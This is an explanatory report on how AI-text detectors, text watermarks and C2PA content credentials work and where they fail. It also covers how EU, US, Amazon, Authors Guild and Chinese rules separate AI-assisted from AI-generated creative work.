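AI detectors find the statistical patterns of AI text in different ways. Binoculars and similar open-source tools measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Pangram is a language model trained to tell the two apart. Both approaches work without help from the AI's maker, whereas checking for a watermark requires it.

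Pangram divides a text into segments, gives each one a probability of being AI-generated, and combines these into an overall score and a label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). The label depends on a cut-off, and a lower cut-off catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

Recent independent tests found very few false positives for the leading detectors. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged none of 200 human texts and caught every unedited text from recent AI models. A sample of 200 is too small to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. In a much larger test, reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which the researchers expected practically no AI text. But it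 caught only 71% of AI texts in languages other than English.

Some detectors are much less accurate than others. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982 out of 1 and GPTZero 0.909. Originality.ai scored 0.897, partly because it wrongly flagged more human text. In a small test of free and commercial tools, *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that Content Detector AI averaged only 55% accuracy on human writing. A claim that an AI detector flagged a story is therefore hard to assess unless it includes the detector's name and version.

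Good detectors also sometimes give different labels to the same article. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, 500 that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors gave different labels to 118 articles, and for 108 of those, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. Nobody knows how these articles were written, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

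Text that detection software doesn't flag may still be AI-generated. In the experiment with 516 general readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that Pangram caught 97% of the prompted AI excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that expert readers disliked, so the AI text that readers liked best was also the hardest to detect. Editing can also make AI text harder to detect. If some novelists on Amazon use fine-tuned models or heavily edit AI text, researchers' Pangram-based estimates of the AI share there are too low.

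### How many flags are right?

Even with a good detector, the share of flags that are right depends on how much of the material is AI-generated. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts and uses a detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones:

| | 20% are AI-generated | 2% are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated manuscripts | 200 | 20 |
| AI-generated manuscripts flagged | 190 | 19 |
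| Human manuscripts flagged | 8 | About 10 |
| All flags | 198 | About 29 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | About 66% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases. But when AI manuscripts are rare, there are so many human ones that wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces a large share of the flags. If the publisher rejected every flagged manuscript in the second case, about a third of those rejected would have been written by people.

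A lower false positive rate largely solves this problem. If Pangram's rate on manuscripts were as low as on the control web pages, about 0.01%, the publisher would expect 0.1 false flags among 980 human manuscripts. Even if only 2% of manuscripts were AI-generated, more than 99% of flags would be right. However, the rate may differ for novels and poems, which are not typical web pages, and false positives become more common when publishers also act on weaker results.

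GPTZero labels texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level with the label. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), few human essays received the "AI" label. Counting "Mixed" labels and low-confidence results as AI too raised the false positive rate about tenfold. If a similar change raised the publisher's false positive rate from 1% to 10%, the publisher would flag 98 human manuscripts along with the 19 AI ones, and only 16% of its flags would be right.

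Repeated testing increases a writer's risk of being falsely flagged. A writer who submits ten stories to a magazine whose detector has a 1% false positive rate has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because whatever in her style triggered one false flag may trigger another. For the same reason, a second flagged story is weaker evidence of AI use than it appears to be.

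### Why AI-assisted work is the hardest case

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested whether detection software flags human writing that AI has lightly edited. The test used academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before today's chatbots existed. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. After light AI edits, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%.

Whether those flags are errors depends on what the person using the detector wants to know. A magazine that bans all AI wording would want these texts flagged. But if its editor takes a flag to mean that AI wrote the piece, she will wrongly accuse someone who wrote a full draft and then had a chatbot polish it.

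A detection score of 80% does not mean that AI wrote 80% of the words, though the percentage makes that misunderstanding more likely. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) makes this point about Pangram, whose percentages are its own output and not an independent measurement of how much AI wrote. If AI changed one word in ten throughout a 1,000-word article, every segment might carry enough of AI's style to be flagged, and the article could score 100% although a person chose 900 of the words.

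Detectors also can't judge some kinds of text. Pangram's documentation for version 4.1, for example, excludes AI translations. If a novelist writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it into English, the translation could therefore receive a score that is no evidence of who wrote the novel.

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI has edited a text, instead of only sorting texts into human and AI. EditLens, for example, can recognise AI-edited text as a separate category. *MixDetect* (2026) points out that such methods still give one label or score for the whole text, and tries to identify AI editing word by word. An editor could then see whether AI had rewritten one paragraph or made small changes on every page.

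Even an exact count of the AI-written words in a text wouldn't show who supplied the ideas. If a chatbot invents the plot of a novel and a novelist writes every sentence, that count is zero.

*StoryScope* (2026) examined narrative choices, which are somewhat closer to a story's ideas than its wording is. The researchers collected stories by human authors and had five AI models write stories from matching prompts, for a total of about 61,600, then measured 304 features of each story. Software could still separate human from AI stories after the researchers had edited them for style, scoring 93.9% on a measure that gives equal weight to each category. But AI had developed its stories from a prompt, so the test doesn't show whether software can tell who devised a plot that a person and a chatbot worked out together.

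A detector also can't identify who used the AI. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel after people online accused its author of using AI. The author denied using AI and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern University's *Book publishing’s AI panic is here* (2026). If that is true, a detector could correctly flag the text even though the author hadn't used AI.

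### Wrongly accused

In *Milan Art Institute's Epic AI Error*, the painter Gwenn Seemel (2024) describes an art organisation's challenge in which judges guessed whether images were human-made. All of them correctly said that a person had made her painting of a waterfall, but the organisers, who had the wrong information about the picture, told them it was AI-generated. Viewers who had also guessed correctly believed they had made a mistake. Seemel has photographs of the painting in progress.

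The illustrator Johanna Tarkela faced a similar accusation after a "detection site" labelled her work machine-generated and people repeated it as fact. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), she asked people to compare a picture with the artist's portfolio before accusing anyone. That comparison is easier for artists with a long record. When readers accused the comics artist Mike Deodato Jr. of using AI, his publisher pointed to his decades of work and recognisable style, according to The Beat's *Mike Deodato Jr. rejects accusations of using AI in AWA’s ULTIMATE OZ*. An old portfolio gives a publisher a reason to support the artist, though it doesn't prove how the artist made a new picture.

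Many cases remain unresolved. In September 2026 the Académie Goncourt, which awards a leading French literary prize, removed a novel by Thélyson Orélien from its longlist because it thought AI had very probably written most of the book. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that Orélien denies this and accusations of plagiarism. Pangram's creator had no doubt that the text contained AI writing but acknowledged that statistical analysis involves some uncertainty.

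Two months later, a newsletter ran the winners of two literary prizes from the Canadian broadcaster CBC through Pangram, which scored both at 100%. Originality.ai then scored the winning story at 97% and the winning poem at 88%. The newsletter called its evidence circumstantial, and both detector companies say their scores aren't proof. But people online mostly shared the percentages without those warnings, according to *Defending the Human* (Trace & Address, 2026). Most independently measured error rates come from articles, web pages and abstracts, so they are a poor guide to how reliable a poem's score is.

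An accusation of using AI can cost a writer a lot of money even if nobody proves it. Jerry Falade's first crime novel was part of a two-book offer reported at more than $2 million. After people who had read the manuscript said it looked like AI, his agents withdrew the novel because they could no longer establish how he had written it, according to *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026). Falade denies using AI and says nobody asked him about it when the rumours began.

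## What can watermarks and content credentials prove?

A text watermark can show that one company's AI probably generated many of the words in a text, and a content credential can show which tools made or edited a file. Neither can prove that a person made a work without AI, which is what a writer or illustrator usually needs to prove to a buyer.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company's model adds to a work while generating it. Only someone with the company's secret key, or a tool that uses the key, can check for it. Anthropic began adding watermarks to Claude's text in August 2026 to comply with EU law. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed and Google already used in Gemini.

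A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, so a model without a watermark picks one at random. In a model with a watermark, the key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Those words keep changing, so the key favours "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in another, and readers can't see a pattern. A checker with the key can work out which words it favoured at each point and count how often the text uses them.

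*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice as a tournament. In a one-round version, the model draws two candidate words at random, favouring likelier words. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible word, as if by tossing a coin for each. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a tie is settled at random. The same key and four tokens always produce the same scores, so a checker can recompute them without the prompt or the model.

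Suppose a word "fits" if its score is 1. About half the words a person writes will fit by chance. For AI, the rate depends on how much choice the model had:

- With two equally suitable words, the model draws the same word twice half the time, and that word has a 50% chance of fitting. The other half of the time it draws both words, and the winner fits unless both scored 0, which is a 75% chance. The average is 62.5%.
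- With three equally suitable words, the average is about 67%.
- With only one suitable word, the rate stays at 50%. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where the second word has to be "Mathematica".

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds with new scores in each, which gives more evidence per word. They compared about 20 million Gemini responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no significant difference in how often users gave them a thumbs up or down.

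### How much text does a checker need?

Take a simplified case in which each choice fits the key 50% of the time by chance and 65% of the time if the AI made it. For a text with *n* choices, the distance from chance is:

standard deviations above chance = (fits − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

*TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, uses the same kind of score to test SynthID-Text. Here are three results:

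| | AI made all 200 choices | AI made 20 choices, checked on their own | AI made 20 of 200 choices, all checked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits expected by chance | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Fits found | 130 | 13 | 103 |
| Standard deviations above chance | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least this many fits in human text | About 1 in 75,000 | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 3 |

The first result is strong evidence that the AI was involved, while the second proves very little. The third is closer to what happens when AI corrects a human draft. Because the checker can't isolate the 20 words that came from the AI, the other 180 obscure them.

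To flag fewer than 1% of human texts, the checker has to require at least 117 of 200 choices to fit the watermark, or 16 of 20. It would then catch about 98% of texts in which the AI made all 200 choices, but only 12% of those in which it made all 20.

One advantage of watermarks over AI detectors is that a checker can calculate the false positive rate in advance, because human writers don't know the key and their text can match it only by chance. With an AI detector, someone has to measure the rate on each kind of writing. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) scored 12,000 human documents with three keys and found no robust departure from what would be expected by chance. None of these tests used Claude's watermark.

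Like a detector's percentage, a high score doesn't show how much of a text the AI wrote. If the AI made a tenth of the 20,000 word choices in a long manuscript, the expected number of fits is 10,300, which is also 4.2 standard deviations above chance. So a manuscript that is 90% human-written can get the same score as a short passage written entirely by AI.

The percentage of fits would be 51.5% for the manuscript and 65% for the passage. But a low percentage could also mean that AI wrote the whole manuscript and someone then reworked it, or that the subject left few free choices.

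Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, proved that locating the watermarked words in a text that mixes human and AI writing is harder than detecting that it contains some. They also proved that methods that judge each word separately cannot reliably classify every word as watermarked or not. An editor could therefore have good evidence that Claude worked on a story without being able to tell which sentences it wrote.

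### Who can run the test?

As of December 2026, a novelist accused of using Claude can't check her own book for Claude's watermark, because Anthropic's detector is in private preview. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the preview is open to organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions.

Testing for a watermark without its key doesn't work well. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test in ten configurations on a Claude model that Anthropic says has a watermark, and never detected the watermark. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.

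Even if the novelist could run the test, a negative result wouldn't prove that she hadn't used AI. The test uses Claude's key, so it can't detect text from Gemini or any other company's model, and many models that people run on their own computers don't add a watermark. Heavy rewriting can also remove the pattern. A book written with Claude in 2025 has no watermark, so the test can't settle most of the current disputes over novels and prizes.

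A company with the watermark key can only roughly estimate how many documents in a large collection came from its model. In one of Ye's tests, the method estimated a share between about 14% and 38% when the true share was 20%. The upper figure depends on an assumption about how much people edit AI text. Without that assumption, it would rise to 100%, because watermarked text looks the same as human text once someone has edited it heavily enough.

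### What does a watermark mean for authorship?

Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". It records who chose the words, and authorship involves more than that:

| How someone made the text | Would Claude's watermark probably be detectable? | What the person contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes a story and Claude corrects the spelling | No | The ideas and nearly all the wording |
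| A person writes a novel in Spanish and Claude translates it | Yes | The whole original novel |
| A person writes a full draft and Claude rewrites every paragraph | Yes | The ideas, the structure and perhaps some wording |
| Claude writes a story from a one-line prompt | Yes | One line |
| Claude invents a plot and a person writes every sentence | No | All the wording |

Text can test positive for a watermark whether a person wrote a single line or an entire novel. A novel that Claude translated into English carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word. A negative result, like one from an AI detector, doesn't show whether AI supplied the plot.

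A strong positive result is good evidence that a writer broke a ban on all AI-generated wording, including AI translations. A prize jury that wants to know whether the named author created the book would still have to find out what Claude did.

### What is in a content credential?

A content credential is a signed record in a file's metadata. It usually follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, OpenAI and the BBC. The record can list when the file was made, the tool used, later edits such as cropping, and whether AI generated or changed any part of the file.

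The software calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It adds the hash to the record and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check whether anyone has changed the picture or the record since.

According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a check can find no record, a "valid" record, which is intact, or a "trusted" record, which is intact and comes from a signer on C2PA's approved list. Neither a valid nor a trusted record proves that the information in it is true. For example, a camera's record can show that the camera took a picture, but not that the scene in front of it was real.

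Records can build up as a picture moves between tools. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that can add them, and Photoshop and Lightroom can add later edits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) from IPTC, a standards body for the news media. If an illustrator combines a scanned watercolour with an AI-generated sky, the editing software can list both as "ingredients" and include any record that each already had. If the sky had no record, the software can note that she added it but not how she got it.

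The tool signs the record, so a signature from Photoshop doesn't identify the illustrator, who needs a separate identity credential for that. IPTC says an identity certificate costs publishers hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, which would be a lot for a freelancer.

IPTC advises news publishers to protect their sources by removing all earlier records of a picture's history before publication and adding a new one with only what they are willing to vouch for. Readers must then rely on the publisher's word because they can't trace the picture back to the camera.

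Content credentials can also fail to distinguish between making an image and processing it. The credential Claude adds to image files it produces shows only that Claude made or processed the file. If an illustrator asks Claude to convert her scanned watercolour to another format, the new file can carry that credential even though she painted the whole picture.

### How often do the records survive?

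Very few pictures online have a content credential. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count, found credentials in 15 of 6,845 website images (0.22%) in July 2026. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. OpenAI's tools had signed six, so in this tiny group a credential more often indicated AI than a camera.

A missing credential proves almost nothing, because the maker may have used a tool that doesn't add one, or a website may have removed it while resizing the picture. C2PA's advice is mixed. Its deployment guidance recommends caution with files that lack a valid credential, while its explainer answers the question of whether to distrust them with "Maybe". Buyers who followed the cautious advice today would be suspicious of nearly every human-made picture on the web, because few have a valid credential.

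Social media platforms often fail to use the information even when it is there. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC analysed which ones the platforms recognised:

| Platform | AI posts labelled | What it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised Google's and OpenAI's, missed Meta's |
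| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Meta's, missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised OpenAI's, missed Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognised some of Meta's |

Incompatible formats cause much of the problem. Meta's generator put its AI notice in ordinary photo metadata rather than a C2PA record. Instagram seems to read only ordinary metadata, and LinkedIn only C2PA records. Pinterest reads both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex records. These failures should be fairly easy to fix. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October 2025, when Indicator found that the five platforms together had labelled 169 of 516 AI posts.

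These audits tested whether platforms label AI pictures. To prove that her picture is human-made, an illustrator needs the whole record to reach the buyer, which is harder. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" symbol on pictures with a valid credential, and users can click it for details. But it removes the record from the copy it displays, so a buyer who downloads the picture can't check the record independently. On most other sites, people can't see credentials unless they have installed a browser extension.

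A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. If the maker has stored a copy of the picture's credential online, a tool can use the watermark to find that copy. Google adds both a C2PA credential and a SynthID watermark to Gemini's images. The difference between watermarks and credentials matters even more for text, because copying words into an email keeps the watermark but leaves behind a credential attached to the document.

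### Are drafts better evidence?

Drafts, sketches and layered image files can support a claim of human work more directly than a watermark or a credential, because they show how the work developed. But the maker chooses which ones to show, and usually nobody else has confirmed their dates. Friedman's objection also applies, since a writer with real notes and early drafts can still have a chatbot finish the book.

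Some writing software records the writing process as it happens. According to *Who Asked for This?* (2026), Grammarly Authorship separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the apps it supports and can replay the session. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that also logs the writer's use of its built-in AI and issues a signed certificate at the end.

Such a log can distinguish cases that a watermark can't. The finished text may carry the same watermark whether Claude rewrote a person's draft or the person polished Claude's. A log would show whose draft came first. It could also show that a translator had pasted in her own Spanish original before asking for an English version.

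But the log covers only what happens inside the software. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) argues that typing records show that a person typed the words, not that she composed them. Even a sound proof of human composition would not show which human wrote the text, according to *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026). Logs can also make honest writers look suspicious. If a novelist drafted in another program and pasted in finished chapters, her log would show large blocks of pasted text and hardly any revision.

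Writers may not want the surveillance either. Zhu and colleagues asked three groups of 30 people to rate Humanly from 1 to 5. People who read the certificates gave it an average of 4.36 for fairness and trust. Writers averaged 3.73 on a similar set of questions, which included how anxious the recording made them. Some writers were uneasy about such detailed monitoring. The platform's developers ran the study, and they didn't test whether an editor would believe a certificate in a real dispute.

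An illustrator can probably show how she made her work more easily than a novelist can. Her layered file contains earlier stages of the picture, her software may sign a list of edits, and she can film herself painting. A novelist may work for two years across notebooks, a phone and several programs, so any log is likely to have gaps. Both need to keep records from the start, because a writer can't record how she wrote a book after her publisher questions it.

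## Where do laws and platforms draw the line between assisted and generated?

Laws, shops and certificates draw the line in different places, so even a complete record of how a novelist worked would not settle whether her book counts as AI-generated. EU labelling rules depend mostly on whether a work could mislead people about real events or public affairs. US copyright depends on whether a person controlled the words or the picture, and Amazon's rule depends on whether a person or AI produced the first version. The same novel can need no label in the EU, have only partial copyright in the United States and fail to qualify for a certificate of human authorship.

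### What needs a label in the EU?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video that their systems produce, and to provide a way to detect it. People and organisations that use AI systems professionally must label deepfakes and some AI text on matters of public interest in a way that people can notice without special tools.

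A novelist who uses a chatbot on a book she plans to sell counts as a professional user, but someone writing for fun does not. The hobbyist has no labelling duty, and neither does a shop that only sells the book.

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking the systems' output. The extra time did not apply to labelling, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

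The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) draw the line for marking AI output at "standard editing". They exempt spelling and grammar correction, minor polishing and AI translation, but require a mark on AI summaries and on rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

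The exemption for translation is surprising, since AI chooses every word of the new text. It makes sense if the aim is to protect readers from being misled, because a faithful translation still conveys what the author wrote. But the exemption doesn't help a literary translator who wants readers to know that AI has replaced her. An AI company can watermark more than the law requires, as Anthropic does with Claude's translations.

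The labelling duty covers much less text, only what someone publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission gives "AI-generated fantasy novels" as an example of text it excludes. It also excludes advertising copy and product descriptions, unless they make claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. The rule therefore does very little to help the copywriters who seem to have lost so much work on freelance platforms.

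A self-published, AI-generated book about climate change needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it. No label is required if someone checks the substance, including the facts, and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. A spelling check or a quick approval is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

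A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without a label, provided an editor has properly checked it. This is reasonable if the label is meant to warn readers about unchecked claims, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to pay for a human reporter's work.

### Deepfakes and works of art

For pictures, audio and video, the labelling duty depends on whether the work is a deepfake. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic photograph of an invented woman can therefore be a deepfake, but a picture of a dragon can't, even if AI made all of it.

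A deepfake in an evidently artistic or fictional work must still be disclosed, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) allows the notice to appear in a film's credits, in a gallery leaflet or on a disc's packaging. The guidelines' examples include films with digital replicas of dead actors and AI music that resembles an existing artist's style. An audiobook can use AI voices for fictional characters without a deepfake label if it doesn't deceive listeners about who is narrating.

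This protects performers better than illustrators. An AI copy of an actor's face or a singer's voice easily counts as a deepfake, but an AI watercolour of a talking fox doesn't, because it doesn't appear to show anything real, even though it competes with an illustrator's work.

### Why did the EU drop its "AI-assisted" category?

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to following Article 50. Independent experts drafted it, and its first version, in December 2025, divided content into two categories. Ashurst, a law firm, describes "fully AI-generated" content, such as an image made from a prompt, as having no authentic human-authored input. "AI-assisted" content combined human and AI work. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) gives the example of replacing a face or voice in something a person had made.

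The second draft removed the two categories. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) gives no separate reason for this, but says the revision simplified that part of the Code and made it more flexible. The change also fits the law better, because Article 50 requires the same basic disclosure for AI-generated and AI-manipulated deepfakes. People who had to label a work therefore gained no legal benefit from deciding which category it belonged to.

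The distinction partly returned in the final Code of June 2026, as a choice of three icons:

| Icon | Meaning in the Code |
|---|---|
| AI + GENERATED | AI generated the whole deepfake or published text |
| AI + MODIFIED | AI manipulated or partly modified it |
| AI | AI played some part, and the user can add details in words or in an interactive layer |

The icons were brought back to help the audience. According to the European Commission, tests in several EU countries found that people noticed and understood the icon better when it included a word such as "modified", and were less sure what AI had done when it didn't. The Code gives no figures from these tests, which didn't cover whether a writer or designer would choose the right icon.

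Only the letters "AI" are compulsory for the Code's signatories. The extra word is recommended, and they can design their own label if it meets the Code's requirements.

According to PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained*, the two detailed icons are "generated", for work with no human-made elements or editorial control apart from prompting, and "modified", for human-made work that AI has altered. An article that AI drafted and a person then heavily rewrote fits neither description. The basic icon would be accurate but would give the reader almost no information about the person's share of the work.

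Around 190 organisations had signed the Code by 31 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The Code may make watermarks easier to check, since signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. However, it lets them restrict checks on ordinary text to verified experts, so a novelist may still be unable to test her own book.

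### Who owns the words in the United States?

US copyright law protects only what a human author created. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image that he said his AI system had made without human creative input. A federal judge ruled against him in 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" (National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). An appeals court upheld the decision in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

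The Thaler ruling gives writers and artists little guidance on AI-assisted work, because Thaler claimed no creative contribution of his own. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not make someone the author of the output. People keep the rights to any of their own work that remains perceptible in the output, and they can own their creative changes to AI material or the way they arrange it.

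The report illustrates the problem with a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the AI filled in those details. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper. The Office reasoned that the user had supplied ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, while the AI had determined how they were expressed.

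Artists who use AI can reply that photographers don't control everything either. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light. Jackson Pollock couldn't control where every drop of paint landed, but he chose the colours and moved the paint himself, and the Office relies on that difference in its report. The Office's view seems right for a short prompt. It is harder to defend when someone uses an image generator to redo one small area after another until the picture matches her plan, and the Office accepts that this kind of control can sometimes be enough for copyright.

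The main test of whether prompting counts as authorship is the case of Jason Allen, who used as many as 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because Allen would not disclaim the AI-generated part (Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Théâtre D’opéra Spatial”*). Allen sued, and in January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold its refusal, again arguing that people who refine or select AI output must limit their claim to their own contributions (The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026)). The case was still pending in July 2026 (Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026)).

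A newer case may matter more to writers who have AI rework their drafts, because it also involves a complete human work that AI then changed. Ankit Sahni took a photograph of a sunset and had an AI tool redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, and Sahni sued in May 2026 (Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026)).

Copyright registration depends largely on applicants' honesty, because the US Copyright Office can't inspect how they worked. Applicants must disclaim any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. In 2022 the Office registered a comic, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and then learned from the author's social media posts that Midjourney had made the pictures. It replaced the registration with a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement of words and images, but not the individual pictures.

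Copyright gives human-made work a commercial advantage even when buyers can't tell it from AI-generated work. If a publisher uses an AI-generated cover, a rival may be free to copy the image. A publisher that wants exclusive rights to a character for toys and sequels therefore has a reason to pay an illustrator. The advantage is much smaller for a picture that will appear once in an online advert, because nobody is likely to copy it and the client may not care if they do. The advantage also depends on would-be copiers knowing or guessing which pictures AI made.

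### Amazon's rule depends on who wrote first

Since September 2023, Amazon has required authors in its Kindle store to disclose AI-generated content. According to Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, text, images and translations are AI-generated if an AI tool created them, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Work is AI-assisted if the author created it and used AI to suggest ideas or to edit, refine or otherwise improve it. Authors don't have to disclose AI-assisted work.

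Amazon's rule makes the order of the work more important than the amount. Suppose one novelist writes a full draft of a chapter and has AI rewrite it, while another has AI write the draft and then rewrites every sentence herself. Amazon would probably call the first chapter AI-assisted and would clearly call the second AI-generated. US copyright law would probably give the second novelist more protection, because she chose the final wording of her chapter and AI chose the final wording of the other.

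Amazon does not say how much AI can change a draft before "refining" it becomes creating a new one. If a chatbot has replaced nearly every sentence of a novelist's draft, the novelist could reasonably argue that the book is either AI-assisted or AI-generated.

Amazon KDP's checks are also vague. Amazon says it uses machine learning, other automation and human reviewers to enforce its content guidelines in general, but the guidelines don't describe any specific test for undisclosed AI text. It may request more information about a book and can reject or remove it, and authors can appeal. Since Amazon doesn't show the disclosures to buyers, readers can't report false ones.

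### Music services

Deezer labels only songs that its detector identifies as fully AI-generated, so a human-made song with an AI backing vocal should have no label. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, set a stricter rule in January 2026, banning music that AI had generated "wholly or in substantial part". It asked users to report suspicious music and reserved the right to remove songs on suspicion alone. Bandcamp therefore doesn't rely entirely on a detector, but "substantial" has no fixed meaning, and musicians may lose sales if someone reports their music by mistake.

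In September 2025 Spotify backed a system of credits that can show separately whether AI was used in the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. These credits are more informative than Deezer's label because they don't force a song into one category. However, the information comes from artists' record labels and distributors, so listeners have to trust them.

### What does "Human Authored" certify?

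The Authors Guild lets writers put a "Human Authored" mark on a book if people wrote its text and AI generated or modified no more than a trivial amount of it. Writers may use common spelling and grammar tools. For heavier editing, the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* suggests asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim co-authorship, as one who rewrote several chapters might.

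The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark covers only the body of the text. An author can use AI for brainstorming, the outline and the index, and can use an AI-generated cover, as long as no AI text appears in the main work. The Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* allow the mark anywhere on the front cover, so it can appear on an AI-generated picture. A buyer could easily misunderstand that, and an illustrator would have good reason to object.

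Authors sign a licence agreement promising that the work qualifies, but the guild doesn't test the books. Each title gets a registration number in a public database. Non-members pay $10 per title and prove their identity through an outside service. The guild also limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, which should discourage people who publish AI novels by the hundred.

An author who lies breaks the contract and could face claims of trademark infringement and fraud. The Authors Guild compares this to a book contract, in which the publisher relies on the author's promise that the work is original. The comparison is fair, but a publisher usually knows its author and can demand its advance back. A reader who has paid $5 for a novel has little reason to investigate, and the guild would have to discover the lie before it could act.

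The guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, and may adopt one if that changes. This reason for avoiding detectors is weaker than it used to be, because some detectors now have very low false positive rates on human writing. A better reason is that the guild's rule allows trivial AI edits, and even light AI editing can trigger a flag, so a strict detector test could reject authors who had followed the rules. The certificate is best understood as a traceable promise, with penalties for anyone caught breaking it.

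### China labels the use of AI itself

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are broader than the EU's. AI services must put hidden labels in the metadata of files they generate, and many must also add a label that users can see or hear. People who post AI-generated material online must declare it, and the rules contain no general exemption for fiction or text that an editor has checked.

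Platforms have to look for the hidden label. If they find one, they must tell viewers that the material is AI-generated. If they find none, they label the material as possibly AI-generated when the user has declared AI use, and as suspected AI-generated when they detect other signs of AI. These three levels of certainty, which the EU icons lack, are sensible because a platform often can't know how someone made a work. But a false positive could still put a "suspected" label on an illustrator's own painting.

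Work labelled as AI-generated can still be protected by copyright. In 2023 a Beijing court upheld a man's copyright in an image he had made with Stable Diffusion, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register a similar image.

### One novel under every rule

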